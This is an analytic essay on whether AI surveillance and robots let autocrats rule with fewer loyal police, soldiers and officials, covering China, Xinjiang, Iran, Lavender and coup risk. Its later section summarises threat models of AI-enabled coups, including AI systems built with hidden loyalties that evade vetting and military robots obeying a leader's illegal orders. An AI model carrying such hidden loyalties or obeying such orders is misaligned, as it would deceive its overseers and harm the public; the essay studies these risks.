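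Among 16.4 million people there are 1,640 real opponents. If the system correctly classifies 99% of opponents and 99% of everyone else, it flags 1,624 opponents and about 163,980 of the other 16,398,360 people. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 165,600 people it flags are opponents.

Suppose an officer can check 200 people a year, about one every working day. Checking everyone flagged in a single scan takes 828 officers, each of whom finds about two real opponents that year. With monthly scans, the checks take about 9,900 officers, roughly as many as worked in all of the Stasi's local offices. If the system wrongly flags only one person per 1,000, the checks for monthly scans take about 1,080 officers.

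The monthly figures assume that each scan flags new people, but many errors would repeat. Someone flagged in January because he has a cousin abroad will be flagged again in February, and an officer who has already cleared him can leave him alone. If every error repeated, 828 officers could do the first year's work, and far fewer would be enough after that. But if officers ignored repeat flags, the system would never catch an opponent they had cleared by mistake.

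Police can also cut the work by scanning fewer people. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), about the political scientist Minxin Pei's book of the same name, reports that Chinese surveillance concentrates on priority people and places. Pei estimates that about 1% of the population is under routine surveillance. Suppose the invented country's police scan only a list of 164,000 people, also 1% of the population, and that the list includes 80% of the opponents. The same 99% system then flags 1,299 opponents and 1,627 others each month. Nearly half of the alarms are correct, and 176 officers can check them all. However, the system never scans the 328 opponents who are not on the list. The police also need records, neighbours and informants to draw up the list.

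### The calibration dilemma

A system that scores people on how suspicious they seem needs a threshold above which the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice of threshold the *autocrat's calibration dilemma*. If the ruler sets it low, the police target innocent people, who may turn against him, but if he sets it high, they miss real opponents.

The table shows the choice for the invented country if the scores of opponents and of everyone else form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to allow the 99% accuracy above.

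| Innocent people flagged | Number flagged per scan | Opponents found | Opponents missed | Officers needed for monthly scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 164,000 | 1,624 | 16 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16,400 | 1,543 | 97 | 1,080 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,640 | 1,353 | 287 | 180 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 164 | 1,068 | 572 | 74 |

Despite this dilemma, a ruler might find the third row quite acceptable. He needs 180 officers, almost half of the alarms are correct, and he finds more than four in five of his opponents. How much the opponents he misses matter depends on who they are. A ruler who misses 287 isolated grumblers is much safer than one who misses the 30 people organising a general strike.

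Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's health codes. During the pandemic, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. The system mistakenly quarantined some people, with no clear explanation or workable appeal. In 2022, depositors in Henan province tried to recover their money from rural banks after a corruption scandal, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. On 7 December the government abruptly dropped most restrictions, while police detained some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

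The episode shows how angry people get when an automated system confines them, but it is weaker evidence about hunting for dissidents. In Henan the software made no error, since officials seem to have misused it on purpose. The protesters were angry about three years of lockdowns, which restricted people whether or not an app had misjudged them. A false alarm in a health code also locks someone in at once, while one in a political system might only make an officer look at a file, in which case the innocent person may never find out.

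### When AI does the checking

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can move the dilemma but not remove it, because opponents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials and vendors distort the data. They write of the first problem that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events."

That is true of one scan at a given accuracy, but a better system or a further check changes the result. If better software moved the two bell curves 30% further apart, the ruler could flag one innocent person in 10,000 and miss about 16 opponents instead of 287. A second check helps because opponents are more common among the people the first check flagged. Before the scan, the odds that a given person is an opponent are 1 to 9,999. Each positive result from an independent check that is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds by 99, so they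 rise to 1 to 101 after one positive result, about even after two, and 97 to 1 after three.

Suppose an AI system does the second check on the 165,600 people flagged. It passes 1,607 opponents and about 1,640 innocent people to human officers, so one scan takes 16 officers instead of 828, and monthly scans take about 195. The second check adds only 17 missed opponents. This almost removes the bottleneck Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, in which alerts pile up on analysts' desks.

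A second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two systems that read the same ambiguous message will probably misread it in the same way. If half of the false alarms come from data that mislead both systems, the second check passes on about 82,800 innocent people, and one scan still takes 422 officers. So new evidence would help an AI checker more than greater intelligence would. It could search bank, travel and phone records that the scan hadn't used, which costs little if the state already holds them. But if the records don't contain the answer, someone has to go and question people.

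The other two reasons are stronger. An opponent who stops writing anything political leaves an AI checker nothing to find, however capable it is. He also becomes a much less effective organiser, so the ruler still gains something. Automation may reduce distortion when data comes straight from phones instead of from officials' reports, but whoever sets the thresholds can still cheat, as in Henan.

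The 99% is itself doubtful, because operators can measure a system's accuracy only on cases where they know the truth. They can count the opponents they caught but not those they missed. If the police force confessions, even the innocent people they arrest will seem to confirm the system's judgement. A ruler could run a chain of AI checks for years and be badly wrong about how well it worked.

So the claim is right if it means that some errors will always remain. It doesn't follow that a ruler will always need thousands of people to deal with them.

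A ruler can also decide not to check at all. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in different countries and finds that human oversight often failed because users didn't comply with it. One of the six is Lavender, which the Israeli military uses to identify militants. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) explains that Lavender's users could act on its recommendations without significant human review. A ruler who skips the check needs fewer analysts, but if he arrested all 165,600 people flagged in the example, he would need guards and cells for 1% of the population, nearly all of them innocent and many with angry families.

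### What surveillance has done for China's rulers

The best evidence that digital surveillance helps a regime comes from comparing Chinese localities that installed it at different times. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts with a ruler who can't tell determined opponents from mildly discontented people, and so spends on welfare and public services to keep the mildly discontented from joining a protest. Once he can identify the determined opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them, and he has less reason to buy off everyone else.

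Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring and later added street cameras. Counties in prefectures (the administrative level above the county) that had finished the first phase by 2005 later spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than other counties, depending on the method. A later phase put camera systems into 660 pilot counties and districts. Each of these arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than the others did. The average was 0.13, so arrests almost doubled. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance.

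The two groups of counties had similar trends beforehand, which makes the results fairly convincing. One weakness is that Xu identified the early finishers by the awards their police received for their work on the project, and a police force that wins awards might have persuaded its government to spend more anyway. The gap in arrests had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

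In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing contracts. They found that local police bought more facial-recognition software in the quarter after unrest. Comparing places with more and less of the software would therefore be misleading about its effect, because police buy it where trouble is likely.

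Their solution was to use the weather, which affects whether a protest happens in a particular place when protests are breaking out in other parts of the country. They found that weather that favours unrest produced less of it where the police already had more of the software. A stock of software one standard deviation larger cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and larger stocks of both software and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI that schools, hospitals and other agencies had bought. The size of the effect is uncertain, and in the simplest version the result is only weakly significant. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

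They also found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks and fewer on patrol. This is the most direct evidence that machines reduce a police state's need for staff. Xu's finding that security spending rose does not necessarily contradict it, because Xu's figures end in 2007 and spending can rise while hiring falls if the money buys equipment. Even with less hiring, the force could keep growing, though more slowly.

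### How many people it still takes

Interviewed by Cheung (2024), Pei attributes control in China less to facial recognition and location tracking than to the staff and organisation of a Leninist party. The domestic security branch of the police probably has only about 100,000 agents, or one for every 14,000 people, whereas a secret police as dense as the Stasi would need 8.4 million. These agents are spread even more thinly than the prewar Gestapo, and like the Gestapo they depend on others to keep watch, including about 2 million uniformed police, workplaces, universities and neighbourhood committees.

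The informants are far more numerous. In China Leadership Monitor, Pei estimates from local government yearbooks that 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, are general informants, most of them unpaid. That is a share similar to East Germany's in 1989, and the estimate leaves out the specialised informants whom the police recruit themselves. So China apparently still has a mass network of informants, even though it has some of the world's most advanced surveillance.

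Pei calls the estimate rough, and the comparison with East Germany is even rougher because the Chinese total includes people who might not have had a file with the Stasi, such as a street sweeper whom a neighbourhood committee has asked to report anything unusual. As in East Germany, nobody knows how many informants are active. China's government may also keep informants because they cost it almost nothing, in which case keeping them would be weak evidence that it needs them.

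Xinjiang is a better test, because informants were scarce there and the government relied heavily on machines. Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* reports that after deadly riots in 2009 the authorities recruited nearly 90,000 new police officers and raised the public security budget by 356%. According to another Jamestown Foundation article, 95% of the advertised posts were for assistant police, mostly for an estimated 7,500 small street stations. At about 12 assistants per station, those stations would need 90,000 people. The region has some 24 million people, so the recruitment added about one officer for every 270 inhabitants to the existing police.

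Some of Xinjiang's police recruits were useful to the government even if their surveillance turned up nothing. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, point out that the posts paid well and required little education, so they attracted many members of ethnic minorities. The jobs kept these people employed and tied them to the state.

The police in Xinjiang also had the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, another of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared. It combines data from many sources and flags people for the police to investigate. According to an official bulletin leaked in 2019, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps. At 200 checks a year per officer, carefully reviewing that week's list would have taken more than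 120 officers a year. The authorities evidently skipped such a review and accepted an enormous number of false alarms, and they needed people to collect and guard the suspects.

All of this happened before language models could check a suspect's records, so an analyst shouldn't assume that the next state to try it will need 90,000 recruits. For a country of 16.4 million whose government can read its citizens' phones, a reasonable estimate would leave out most informants who only report conversations, keep those inside closed groups, and add the officers who check the system's alarms. There would be between about 200 and 10,000 of these officers, depending on the system's accuracy and on whether AI does part of the checking. At the low end, each officer would matter far more than any Stasi informant did, because if only 200 people see the alarms, a hundred of them could agree to overlook half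 the alarms.

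## Judging whether machines can replace police and soldiers

Surveillance systems can flag a dissident, but someone still has to act on the alert. After 2022, Iran's rulers automated much of the surveillance for one unpopular law, the compulsory hijab law. Three years later they faced an uprising that their cameras could not stop.

### Iran, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died in the custody of Iran's morality police, who had arrested her for allegedly breaking hijab rules. Protests spread across the country, and the crackdown killed hundreds of people (AFP, *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests*, 2026). The government then put up street cameras with software that detects women without a hijab. Police texted warnings to drivers and impounded cars. They also gave approved members of the public an app,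 Nazer, to report the number plates of cars carrying women without a hijab. UN investigators condemned these measures, which a headline in Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025) called "online, app-based repression".

Although cameras let each enforcer handle far more cases, many women kept leaving their hair uncovered, evidently because they would rather risk a fine or an impounded car than obey. The government could have raised the penalties, but in December 2024 it held back a harsher dress law that parliament had passed, apparently because it feared new protests.

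New protests nevertheless began on 28 December 2025 over an economic crisis and spread to more than 200 cities in all 31 provinces. On the evening of 8 January 2026 the government cut off the internet and mobile phones, and the next day Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to act "without any restraint". The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) lists the forces that deployed on the night of the 8th: the Revolutionary Guards (a military force separate from the regular army), the Basij militia, police special units and plainclothes agents. Witnesses saw them fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. In Karaj they used tear gas to trap demonstrators in narrow alleys and then opened fire, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission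 says* (2026). The commander of the police special units claimed that his men had used no firearms.

Nobody knows how many people they killed. Four estimates show the range.

| Who counted | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, January 2026 | 3,117 | Everyone, including members of the security forces |
| Iran Human Rights, September 2026 | Over 4,200 | Only victims whom the group could identify |
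| HRANA, February 2026 | Over 7,000 | Up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces, among others |
| Highest estimates | Over 30,000 | Mostly hospital figures and unnamed officials |

HRANA, a US-based rights group, checks each death through activists inside Iran. TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026) reports that HRANA's count was 6,126 in late January and that the Associated Press could not verify it independently because of the blackout. By late February HRANA had another 11,744 cases under review. If it confirmed every one, its total would be about 18,750. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the toll may have exceeded 30,000, a figure that rests partly on doctors' belief that hospitals were officially registering fewer than a tenth of the deaths. That may be true, but nobody has published close to that many names. The UN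 investigators gave no total of their own, but they had "strong grounds to believe" that the true number was significantly higher than the official one, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's summary, *UN* (2026).

### Who had to obey in January

Even the lower death counts show that a great many enforcers obeyed. Iran Human Rights dated 3,356 of the deaths to 8 and 9 January, about 91% of those it could date, and found victims in 30 of the 31 provinces, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*. With shooting in so many places within two days, the government had little chance to move loyal units between cities. If it needed just 50 willing gunmen in each of 200 cities, it needed 10,000 in all, and Tehran alone must have taken many times 50. Others had to drive, guard buildings and hold tens of thousands of detainees.

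Anastasopoulos and Lian also credit foreign Shia militias with helping the regime survive. The UN list for the night of 8 January contains only Iranian forces, but an Iraqi source told CNN a week later that nearly 5,000 Iraqi fighters had crossed the border. Recruits reportedly received $600 each, so 5,000 would have cost about $3 million. Foreigners have no relatives in the crowd, which makes them useful to a ruler who doubts his own police. But 5,000 men across 200 cities is an average of 25 per city. They could have reinforced wavering Iranian forces in a few places, but Iranians must have done most of the killing.

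Machines did help with cutting the phones, since a few network engineers could cut off more than 80 million people. Many people who went out on 9 January didn't know how many had died the night before, according to Iran Human Rights. The blackout may have affected the gunmen too, because a policeman who can't phone his cousin in another city can't find out whether the police there are refusing orders.

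American and Israeli airstrikes began on 28 February and soon killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but Iran's enforcers kept obeying orders. Between March and August, the authorities executed at least 29 men over the protests. The enforcers evidently served the regime, or feared what would follow it, and their obedience did not depend on one person.

Iran shows that a state can automate much of its surveillance and still need thousands of people willing to shoot. It doesn't follow that machines can't repress people, because Iran's cameras were there to enforce a dress code and nobody had built machines to clear a square.

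### How many people a machine takes

Unmanned aircraft have not always saved labour. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took 168 people, including mechanics and the analysts who studied its video. The larger Global Hawk took 300, while a piloted F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission. The drones kept pilots out of danger but produced a great deal of video that people had to watch.

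Small drones take far fewer people. In Ukraine, a cheap exploding quadcopter usually has a crew of three or four soldiers. One flies it, another often flies a second drone to find the target, and someone prepares the explosives. Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones on 1 June 2025, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said each had its own operator.

Experiments have gone much further. In 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a single commander direct a swarm of more than 100 air and ground vehicles through a mock town. Oregon State University researchers found that the commanders' workload often became too high, though only for a few minutes at a time. The vehicles carried no live weapons, the exercise did not resemble facing a hostile crowd, and other people launched and repaired the machines.

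A simple calculation shows what the number of robots per operator is worth to a ruler. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose he wants to cover 1,000 guard posts day and night. A week has 168 hours and a guard works about 40 of them, so with holidays and sickness each post takes about five people, or 5,000 in all. If he uses robots instead, each operator directs *r* of them, and each robot needs *m* maintenance workers, he needs

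5 × 1,000/*r* + 1,000*m*

people.

| Robots per operator | One maintainer per robot | One maintainer per ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 100 | 1,050 | 150 |

If each robot needs its own operator, the ruler needs more people than he did before automation. If one operator can direct a hundred robots, almost everyone left is a mechanic, so better software for directing the robots hardly helps him, and he gains more from robots that rarely break down.

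The number of robots one person can direct also depends on how much unrest there is. If each robot needs a human decision for 30 seconds an hour, one operator could in theory handle 120. If a crowd is pressing on every post and each robot needs six minutes an hour, one operator can handle only ten. The ruler then needs twelve times as many operators, at a time when they have the most reason to refuse. The same problem arose with police, who could cover for one another until every province rose at once.

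The ruler can escape it by letting the machines use force without human approval, or by having people approve force almost instantly.

### Lavender

Israel's army has come close to the second option. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, it used the Lavender system to score residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers described the system in an account published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found about 10% of its choices wrong. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

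The army disputes this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The six officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't test their accounts. But an army can require independent checks while its officers ignore the rule under pressure. Sania and colleagues call such rules "symbolic safeguards", meaning accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces.

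If the officers are right, the system saved a lot of work. One person could approve 37,000 people at 20 seconds each in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If analysts spent a day on each person and did 200 a year, as the officers checking alarms did in the earlier example, the same job would take 185 of them a full year. By the army's sample, about 3,700 of those approved would have been the wrong people.

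An officer approving strikes could still say no, but in 20 seconds he could find almost no grounds for refusing. Refusing would also have changed little, since the next officer on shift could approve the same name. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, publicly refused to take part in the surveillance of Palestinians, and the unit carried on without them. A refusal might have mattered more if it had come from the people who decided how high a score was enough and how many civilians the army would accept killing along with each target, but there are far fewer of them, and an army can choose them carefully.

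Lavender only selected people as targets. Killing them still required pilots, ground crews and people to supply the bombs, all of whom could refuse as before, though a pilot who receives a set of coordinates knows less about the target than the officer who approved it. The software therefore replaced most of the analysts but not the people who carried out the strikes.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

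The Soviet Union had tried to rely less on human decisions decades earlier, with nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe a semi-automatic system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once the leadership had switched it on, the system worked in stages:

1. Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet territory.
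2. If they found any, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead too and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

That official could still refuse. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history of the system, its designers considered removing people altogether and decided against it. So even a state determined to retaliate after its leaders' deaths kept a person at the last step. But fewer people had to agree. A few officers on duty replaced the usual chain of command from the leadership down, and they made up a very small blocking group. A ruler who automates repression might also end up depending on a few people who could refuse.

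Schwartz and Horowitz ask why a state might want such a system. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer can be programmed to launch anyway, so a leader who hands over control can make the threat more believable. They tested this on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public, who read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned other countries not to help. All three studies gave some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more believable or more effective than those that left the decision to people, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence as somewhat inconsistent. The studies also concern nuclear war between states, and nobody has run the same experiment on threats against protesters.

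The reasoning still applies. In the earlier example of batons and bullets, 2,000 protesters could turn up safely because shooting them would have cost the government too much. If the government could commit in advance to using machines that shot at any crowd, the protesters would have to take the threat seriously. But the machines would have to be impossible to switch off, or the protesters would expect someone to do it, and few rulers would want guns in their own capital that they couldn't stop. Robots are more likely to help a ruler by saving him the extra pay his enforcers get for shooting.

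### Five tasks, from easier to harder

Police work includes jobs that vary widely in how hard they are for a machine to do. The table lists five, roughly in order of difficulty.

| Task | What machines have done | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a fixed place | Remote-controlled guns have stood along the Gaza border fence for years | Repairs, reloading, and dealing with anyone who gets past |
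| Dispersing a crowd | Israeli drones dropped tear gas on protesters in Gaza in 2018 | Launching, refilling, and keeping the crowd from coming back |
| Holding territory | Ukrainian robots have attacked and defended positions at the front | Supply, repairs, and governing the people who live there |
| Searching homes | Police robots and small drones look inside buildings before officers enter | Opening cupboards, questioning the family, recognising what matters |
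| Arresting someone | Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian robots | Restraining a person who resists, and taking them to a cell |

Guarding is the easiest job to automate because the machine stays in one place and can treat anyone who approaches as an intruder. In Ukraine, a robot with a heavy machine gun held one position for 45 days, according to the corps that used it, though soldiers had to service and reload it every couple of days. But an attacker can plan how to disable fixed machines. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to knock out the cameras and remote-controlled guns on the Gaza fence, and too few soldiers were behind them to stop the attack.

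Emptying a street takes even less skill if the ruler doesn't care whom he hurts. Since 2024, Russian drone crews have chased civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that these attacks were crimes against humanity and had driven people to flee. The crews flew the drones from across a river, with no Russian soldiers in the city. Each drone still had a pilot who could have refused, but the pilots were far from their victims and, as Russians attacking a foreign city, unlikely to know any of them.

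Arrest is at the bottom of the table because it requires physically handling people. The Russian soldiers who surrendered to robots expected to die if they didn't, so they walked where the machines led them. A student who sits down in the road and goes limp is much harder for a robot to move, unless it threatens to kill her. In 2016, Dallas police had no robot that could arrest a gunman who had killed five officers, and they ended the standoff by killing him with a bomb delivered by a robot.

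### Could robots soon do the rest?

People who expect robots to replace police and soldiers can point to the war in Ukraine, which has made drones cheap and plentiful. In late 2024 Ukraine's government said the country could make four million a year. That December a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. The brigade still needed people to operate the machines, but most of that work is steering and spotting, which software is getting better at.

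Drone failure rates at the front may also make drones look less useful against civilians than they would be. In early 2025 the British defence institute RUSI estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's exploding quadcopters never reached their targets. Much of that is due to bad weather, soldiers who know how to hide, and jamming, which protesters in a square have no equipment to do.

The more worrying argument is that a ruler needs robots only for the jobs his people might refuse. These aren't limited to shooting, since Stasi offices in East Germany ignored an order to make arrests in 1989. But an order to fire into a crowd of their own countrymen is the one most likely to split an army, and firing into a crowd is a simple task for a machine. A ruler might therefore keep all his police for arrests and searches and buy just enough machines to do the shooting, which would leave his payroll almost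 unchanged.

The first argument against replacing police and soldiers with machines is that robots lack the dexterity to search a flat or hold a struggling person without injuring them, even though software can now write and reason well. Residents can make the job harder by locking doors, blocking stairs or throwing a blanket over the camera. Killing everyone who resists is a poor substitute for searches and arrests, because a ruler usually wants taxes and labour from the same people. Machines on a street also need protection. A crowd can overturn a robot, and when one breaks down, somebody has to retrieve it from an area where it was recently shooting at people.

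A ruler would also need a large number of machines. Iran had to act in more than 200 cities at once. Keeping 100 armed drones and 20 ground robots ready in each would take more than 20,000 drones and 4,000 robots, with batteries, spare parts and trained crews, all sitting unused for years in case of an uprising. A few rich states could probably afford this. Others would have to concentrate their machines in the capital, which might protect the leader but leave him unable to hold the provinces.

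The arguments that robots cannot replace police and soldiers are strong for arrests and searches but weak for guarding and dispersing crowds. A ruler who had bought the necessary machines could plausibly use them today to guard his palace and clear the square outside it, with people steering or supervising them. No state is publicly known to have put down a mass uprising mainly with machines, so nobody outside a government can be sure how well this would work.

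The invented police force described earlier can illustrate partial replacement. It has 2,000 officers in each of 20 provinces and needs 1,500 to hold each one. Suppose that 500 of the 1,500 guard buildings, 400 disperse crowds, 400 make arrests and 200 search homes, and that machines cut the people needed for guarding by 80% and for dispersal by 60%, even after counting operators and mechanics. Each province then needs 100 + 160 + 400 + 200 = 860 officers, so the ruler needs 17,200 loyal officers across the country instead of 30,000.

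With the machines, the ruler still needs 860 police to hold a province. But if he keeps all 2,000 on the payroll, the number who must refuse before he loses it more than doubles, from 501 to 1,141, or from about a quarter of the force to more than half. If he kept only 900, 41 refusals would be enough. A ruler who wants machines to protect him from refusal therefore has a reason to keep paying police he could do without, and an outside analyst shouldn't take a large police force as a sign that he depends on it.

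## Finding the people the machines still depend on

In the invented police force, machines cut the number of loyal officers the ruler needs in each province from 1,500 to 860. Better machines might also take over arrests and searches, and some researchers think a ruler could eventually do without police, officials and allies.

### The case for a ruler who needs nobody

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country and run it without anyone's support. The new ruler could then use AI systems to replace even the allies who had helped him.

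In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers seized power but eventually handed it back because so many people were unhappy with their government. The soldiers had the guns but still needed the rest of society to keep the country working. Davidson thinks that with powerful enough AI, a military government might replace the people who wouldn't cooperate, which past usurpers couldn't do.

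Forethought identifies three risks. One is *singular loyalty*, in which developers build AI systems to obey one person or a small group above law or office. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because people will press for government systems to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the army, which gives him a respectable reason to demand obedience. In one hypothetical scenario, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders. The risk arises only if AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, the state deploys it widely, and the systems put the leader's orders first, whether by design or by neglect.

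An AI system with a *hidden loyalty* appears to serve an institution but really serves somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that made it. This risk also requires wide deployment, and someone has to build in the loyalty without colleagues or the people who vet the system noticing. Forethought concedes that the deception that researchers could train into AI in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that detection will improve too. If a hidden loyalty did go undetected, an analyst could count every operator correctly and still miss the person who controls the machines.

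*Exclusive access* means that a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. They could use it for strategy, propaganda or weapons research without the state deploying anything. But they need a large lead over their rivals, and they have to keep their best systems from employees, regulators and the public until they succeed.

For all three risks, Forethought assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It also assumes that AI can do physical work, including through robots that fully replace soldiers. It says these abilities were far beyond AI systems at the time of writing. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make enough of them. Covering 1,000 guard posts day and night takes 8.76 million hours a year, so at $18 an hour the robots would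 cost about $158 million, as much as 5,000 human guards paid $31,500 each. At $1 an hour they would cost under $9 million. But these savings depend on robots being able to do a guard's job, and they still struggle with arrests and searches.

A ruler would not need people if machines could do everything people do, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions are true. Taking power may also require a much smaller force than keeping it. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson thinks that 10% of a country's military AI could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. But a ruler who faces unrest in 200 cities, as Iran's did, needs forces that can act in all of them.

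### The people who remain

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a ruler who still needs a few people. He argues that autocracies are constrained by their need for humans to carry out orders, because humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. AI-enabled autocracies "would not have such limits". His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He has the same worry about democracies, whose safeguards against using the army and intelligence services at home could fail if the tools need only a few operators.

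This is Arendt's point about robot soldiers, and the Stasi offices that ignored the order to make arrests in 1989 support it. Iran is a harder case for Amodei. He published his essay on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), less than three weeks after Iranian security forces had shot thousands of people. Enforcers can be willing to do almost anything when a regime chooses them well, so machines would add less to the power of such a regime than to one whose soldiers might refuse.

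Amodei also calls chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", and wants democracies to stop selling them to China's government. The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and the ban would suit a company with Chinese rivals. But chips are hard to make whatever Amodei's motives are, so even the ruler he fears would depend on the people who make them.

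The table lists the people a ruler still needs while automation is partial. The times are rough judgements.

| Role | What they could withhold | When the ruler would feel it | Who could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of credentials | Passwords, codes and approvals | At once for new orders, perhaps never for standing ones | Nobody, unless there are spare holders |
| Operators | Steering and supervision | Within minutes or hours | Other trained operators |
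| Power workers | Electricity and fuel | Within hours, or weeks if he has generators | Very few people at short notice |
| Maintainers | Charging, reloading and repairs | Within days or weeks | Mechanics from the army or industry |
| Model developers | Updates, corrections or access | At once if he rents the model, after months if he has a copy | Other developers, and perhaps AI |
| Parts suppliers | Batteries, motors and sensors | After months | Other factories, or smugglers |
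| Chip makers | New chips | After years | A few companies worldwide |

Like enforcers, the people the machines depend on count as part of the loyal coalition only if nobody could replace them in time. Chip makers hardly matter to a ruler who has to survive a week of protests, but matter a great deal to one who hopes to rule for 20 years.

Credential holders may be able to block changes to a system without stopping it, so they may be less powerful than their small number makes them seem. In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to the city's computer network. He spent more than a week in jail before he gave them to the mayor. Meanwhile, nobody else could change the network's settings, but it kept working. Guard robots that already have their orders might likewise stay at their posts after a credential holder walks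 away.

Power workers have helped to bring down a government. In May 1974 opponents of Northern Ireland's new power-sharing government called a general strike, and power station workers cut the electricity supply. The army couldn't run the stations without the engineers, and the government fell after two weeks. Armed groups also contributed by blocking roads, and many Protestants backed the strike. Power cuts affect hospitals and homes as well as police stations, and a ruler who gives his data centres and charging stations their own generators would escape most of the effects.

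Developers matter much more if the ruler rents the model than if he owns a copy. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's cloud. Unit 8200 had carried on when some of its reservists refused to take part in surveillance, but Microsoft could withdraw a whole service at once, though the unit had reportedly begun to move its data elsewhere. A ruler with his own copy of a model could keep using it without the developers, but it would become outdated as his opponents learned its weaknesses. Forethought expects AI to replace many of the researchers too, which could leave a few executives in control of development.

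Suppliers of parts and chips take the longest to affect a ruler when they stop selling. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped selling Iran parts for its F-14 fighters, but some were still flying four decades later, with parts that Iran had made, smuggled or taken from other aircraft. Chips that a ruler already owns also keep working when sales stop. Amodei mentions that undemocratic governments could seize the data centres that foreign companies have built in their countries. This would let them run advanced AI, but wouldn't give them the ability to develop it.

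A ruler can't frighten foreign suppliers into cooperating, because his police can't reach them. But a company's board or a foreign government can commit thousands of employees with a single decision, so an analyst should count the people who make that decision, not the whole workforce.

### When several people hold the keys

A state can require several credential holders to approve an order before the machines accept it. The organisation that coordinates the internet's address system protects one of its master keys this way, requiring at least three of seven appointed people to take part in using it. Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should also need approval from several people.

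Suppose three of five holders must agree. The ruler then needs at least three loyal holders, and three refusals stop the system because only two holders are left. If more of the five had to agree, the ruler would need more loyal holders and fewer refusals would stop the system, as with the machine operators in the earlier example.

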